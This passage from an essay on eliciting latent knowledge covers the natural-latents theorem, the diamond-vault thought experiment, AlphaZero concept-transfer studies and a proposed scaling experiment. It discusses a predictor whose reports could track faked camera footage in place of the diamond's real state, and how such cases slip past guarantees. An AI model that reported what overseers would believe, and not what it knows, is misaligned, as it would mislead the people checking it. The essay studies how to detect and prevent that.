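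Alice can then be certain that *B* determines *A*, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if she could work out *A* from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone. This condition is called redundancy, and a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. We can measure it in either half of the container, and once we know it, examining the molecules in one half gives us almost no further information about those in the other.

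The proof starts from the fact that everything the observations share has to pass through Bob's variable, *B*. If *A* is something they share, *B* must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his hidden variable, so a guarantee that covers every possible Bob has to let us calculate *A* from either one alone.

The theorem still holds if the conditions are only approximately true. If *B* satisfies mediation exactly and either observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about *A*, then *B* leaves at most 2ε bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Alice's variable is whether a coin mostly lands heads in a batch of 1,000 flips, and Bob's is the coin's exact bias. Two batches nearly always give Alice the same answer unless the coin is almost fair. On average, ε is about 0.058 bits, so Bob's variable leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

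For the vault, let Alice be the owner, Bob the predictor, and the two observations the footage from two cameras. On ordinary days either camera shows whether the diamond is there, so its presence is close to a natural latent. But a thief who fools both cameras breaks the redundancy condition in exactly the cases she is worried about. Suppose this has happened in one of every thousand cases where both cameras show a diamond. Either camera then leaves her with an uncertainty of

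−0.001 × log₂(0.001) − 0.999 × log₂(0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits

and the theorem allows the translation to leave twice that. A variable that records only what the cameras show leaves 0.011 bits. It can therefore satisfy the guarantee while missing every hidden theft.

The owner could choose observations that are harder to fake at the same time, such as a pressure plate reading and an in-person inspection. The theorem would then guarantee more, provided that her probabilities for those observations still matched the predictor's. A network that predicts only footage may not assign probabilities to them.

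Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of observations. Where one does, the theorem shows that a translation exists, but not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell leave people with "the hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents". The theorem also doesn't give the translation's length, so we can't use it to determine whether the translation is shorter than a model of human belief.

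### Shared and unshared concepts in chess

Chess offers some evidence about how far a model's concepts converge with ours. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level without seeing a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the model's internal representations.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives a more mixed picture. This later study examined a different network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which the researchers credit with the network's superior play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. The network may start from concepts we share and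 build others from them. That would help the vault's owner if the predictor's early layers already contained the diamond's location, but not if the predictor inferred a theft only in its deeper layers.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the concepts that people *don't* share, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They started with positions where AlphaZero clearly preferred one continuation to another. If *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and rejected continuations, they searched for a direction *v* that involved few neurons and satisfied

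*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every move *t*

They reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid. This needs no human labels, because AlphaZero's own search supplies the preferences.

They then kept only the directions whose concepts were teachable, meaning that another AI system could learn them from examples and use them to choose better moves in similar positions. The concepts also had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

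One surviving concept appears in a position where White's queen and rook threaten the black king. Most players would press the attack by capturing with the rook. AlphaZero retreats the queen instead, planning to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say that such concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them, so they taught with examples. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried more puzzles. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports the following scores, with 36 to 48 puzzles for each player over the whole experiment:

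| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the sample was small. Judging by the percentages, three of them probably had 12 puzzles per round and the fourth had 16. If so, the group went from 13 correct answers to 24, out of 52, and the fourth grandmaster solved just one more puzzle than before. Some of the gain might also have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. Researchers could separate these effects from learning the concepts by showing a comparison group equally strong moves that share no concept.

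The result is still encouraging, because it suggests that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows without having a word for it. It doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts people could learn, since the researchers had discarded the concepts that another AI system couldn't learn. Their students were also among the best players in the world.

### Why winning is a better check than agreement

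The rules of chess determine who wins, regardless of what anyone believes about good play. If learning a concept makes players win more often, the concept must contain something true about chess, even if every expert thought it absurd. The human simulator has no advantage on this test, because repeating what players already believe won't make them stronger.

The grandmaster study didn't quite run this test, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, instead of using the results of games. That is reasonable when the program is far stronger than its students, but the students would also have scored well by learning its mistakes.

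Testing for better play takes a lot of games. Under the Elo system for rating players, someone rated *d* points above an opponent expects to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the available points. A concept worth 20 rating points would raise a player's expected score against an equal from 50% to 52.9%. Telling that apart from luck could take around 1,200 games, though fewer if many were draws. A small chess program could play them overnight after learning the concept, so researchers could run the test without human students.

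Few other subjects have such a check on whether a concept is useful. Schut and colleagues note that checking is harder at the frontiers of science or medicine, where results may take years and depend on many other things. Formal mathematics is closer to chess, since a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what anyone expected.

If the vault's owner learned a concept from the predictor, she couldn't tell whether it meant "the diamond is there" or "the camera will show a diamond" by checking whether it helped her forecast the footage, because both would help equally. Unless she goes to look in the vault, she can observe only the footage, whereas in chess we can observe the outcome we care about.

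### The objection from computational irreducibility

Some critics believe that no amount of effort will make large networks easy enough to analyse. They appeal to *computational irreducibility*, the idea that we can't predict certain systems any faster than by letting them run. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between, but ecologists have no such shortcut for a forest. If an advanced AI system interacting with the world is like the forest, studying its circuits won't reveal what it will do, and trying to extract its knowledge that way may fail too.

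This is a reasonable objection to predicting all of a system's behaviour from its parts, but the owner can let the predictor run through all its steps and then read one fact from the state it reaches. In the Game of Life, we may have to perform 10¹² updates to find out what a grid of a million cells will look like after a million steps. Once we have done that, we can find out whether there is a glider at a certain place by checking about 25 cells.

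People who make the objection generally accept that we can predict coarse properties of complex systems. A standard example is the temperature of a gas, which was also an example of a natural latent. Whether a diamond is on a pedestal also seems to be a coarse property, because it depends very little on what any particular atom is doing.

Irreducibility would matter if the predictor never computed the fact the owner wants, so that she had to simulate more of the world herself, or if she asked about consequences far beyond the predictor's forecast. It doesn't show that reading a fact already present in the predictor's state takes a lot of computation, and it has no bearing on how hard it is to find the right map.

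### Measuring the cost

Researchers could measure how the length of the translation changes as predictors improve. They would train increasingly capable predictors on footage from a simulated vault. For each one, they would look for the shortest translation that gives the diamond's location with 99% accuracy on held-out thefts, including thefts that fool people.

Researchers should first fit the maps using the simulator's own records. The vault's owner could never do this, but it separates whether a short map exists from whether an analyst can find it. As a control, they would fit maps of the same length to untrained networks, to check that the maps weren't working out the answer themselves. Another team, without the records, would then try to find equally good maps by reverse engineering, and log the hours and computation they used.

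Suppose that the shortest map grows in proportion to *N*^*a*, where *N* is the size of the predictor. A predictor a thousand times larger would need the following:

| Growth rate *a* | The map becomes |
|---|---|
| 0 | no longer |
| 0.3 | 8 times longer |
| 1 | 1,000 times longer |
| 1.2 | about 4,000 times longer |

If *a* is near zero, the translation would stay short, and larger models would pose little threat to the case for interpretability. If *a* is between zero and one, the translation would eventually outgrow any fixed model of human belief, but its size relative to the predictor would fall, so an analyst with good software might keep up. If *a* is above one, the translation would eventually be larger than the predictor, which is the worst case that ARC described.

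Accuracy might also stop improving no matter how long the researchers allowed the maps to be. They would then need to check whether the predictor knew about the thefts, by testing whether it correctly forecast their later consequences. If it did know, and more flexible kinds of map were no more accurate, that would be the best evidence available that the predictor's knowledge of the diamond can't be translated into human terms.
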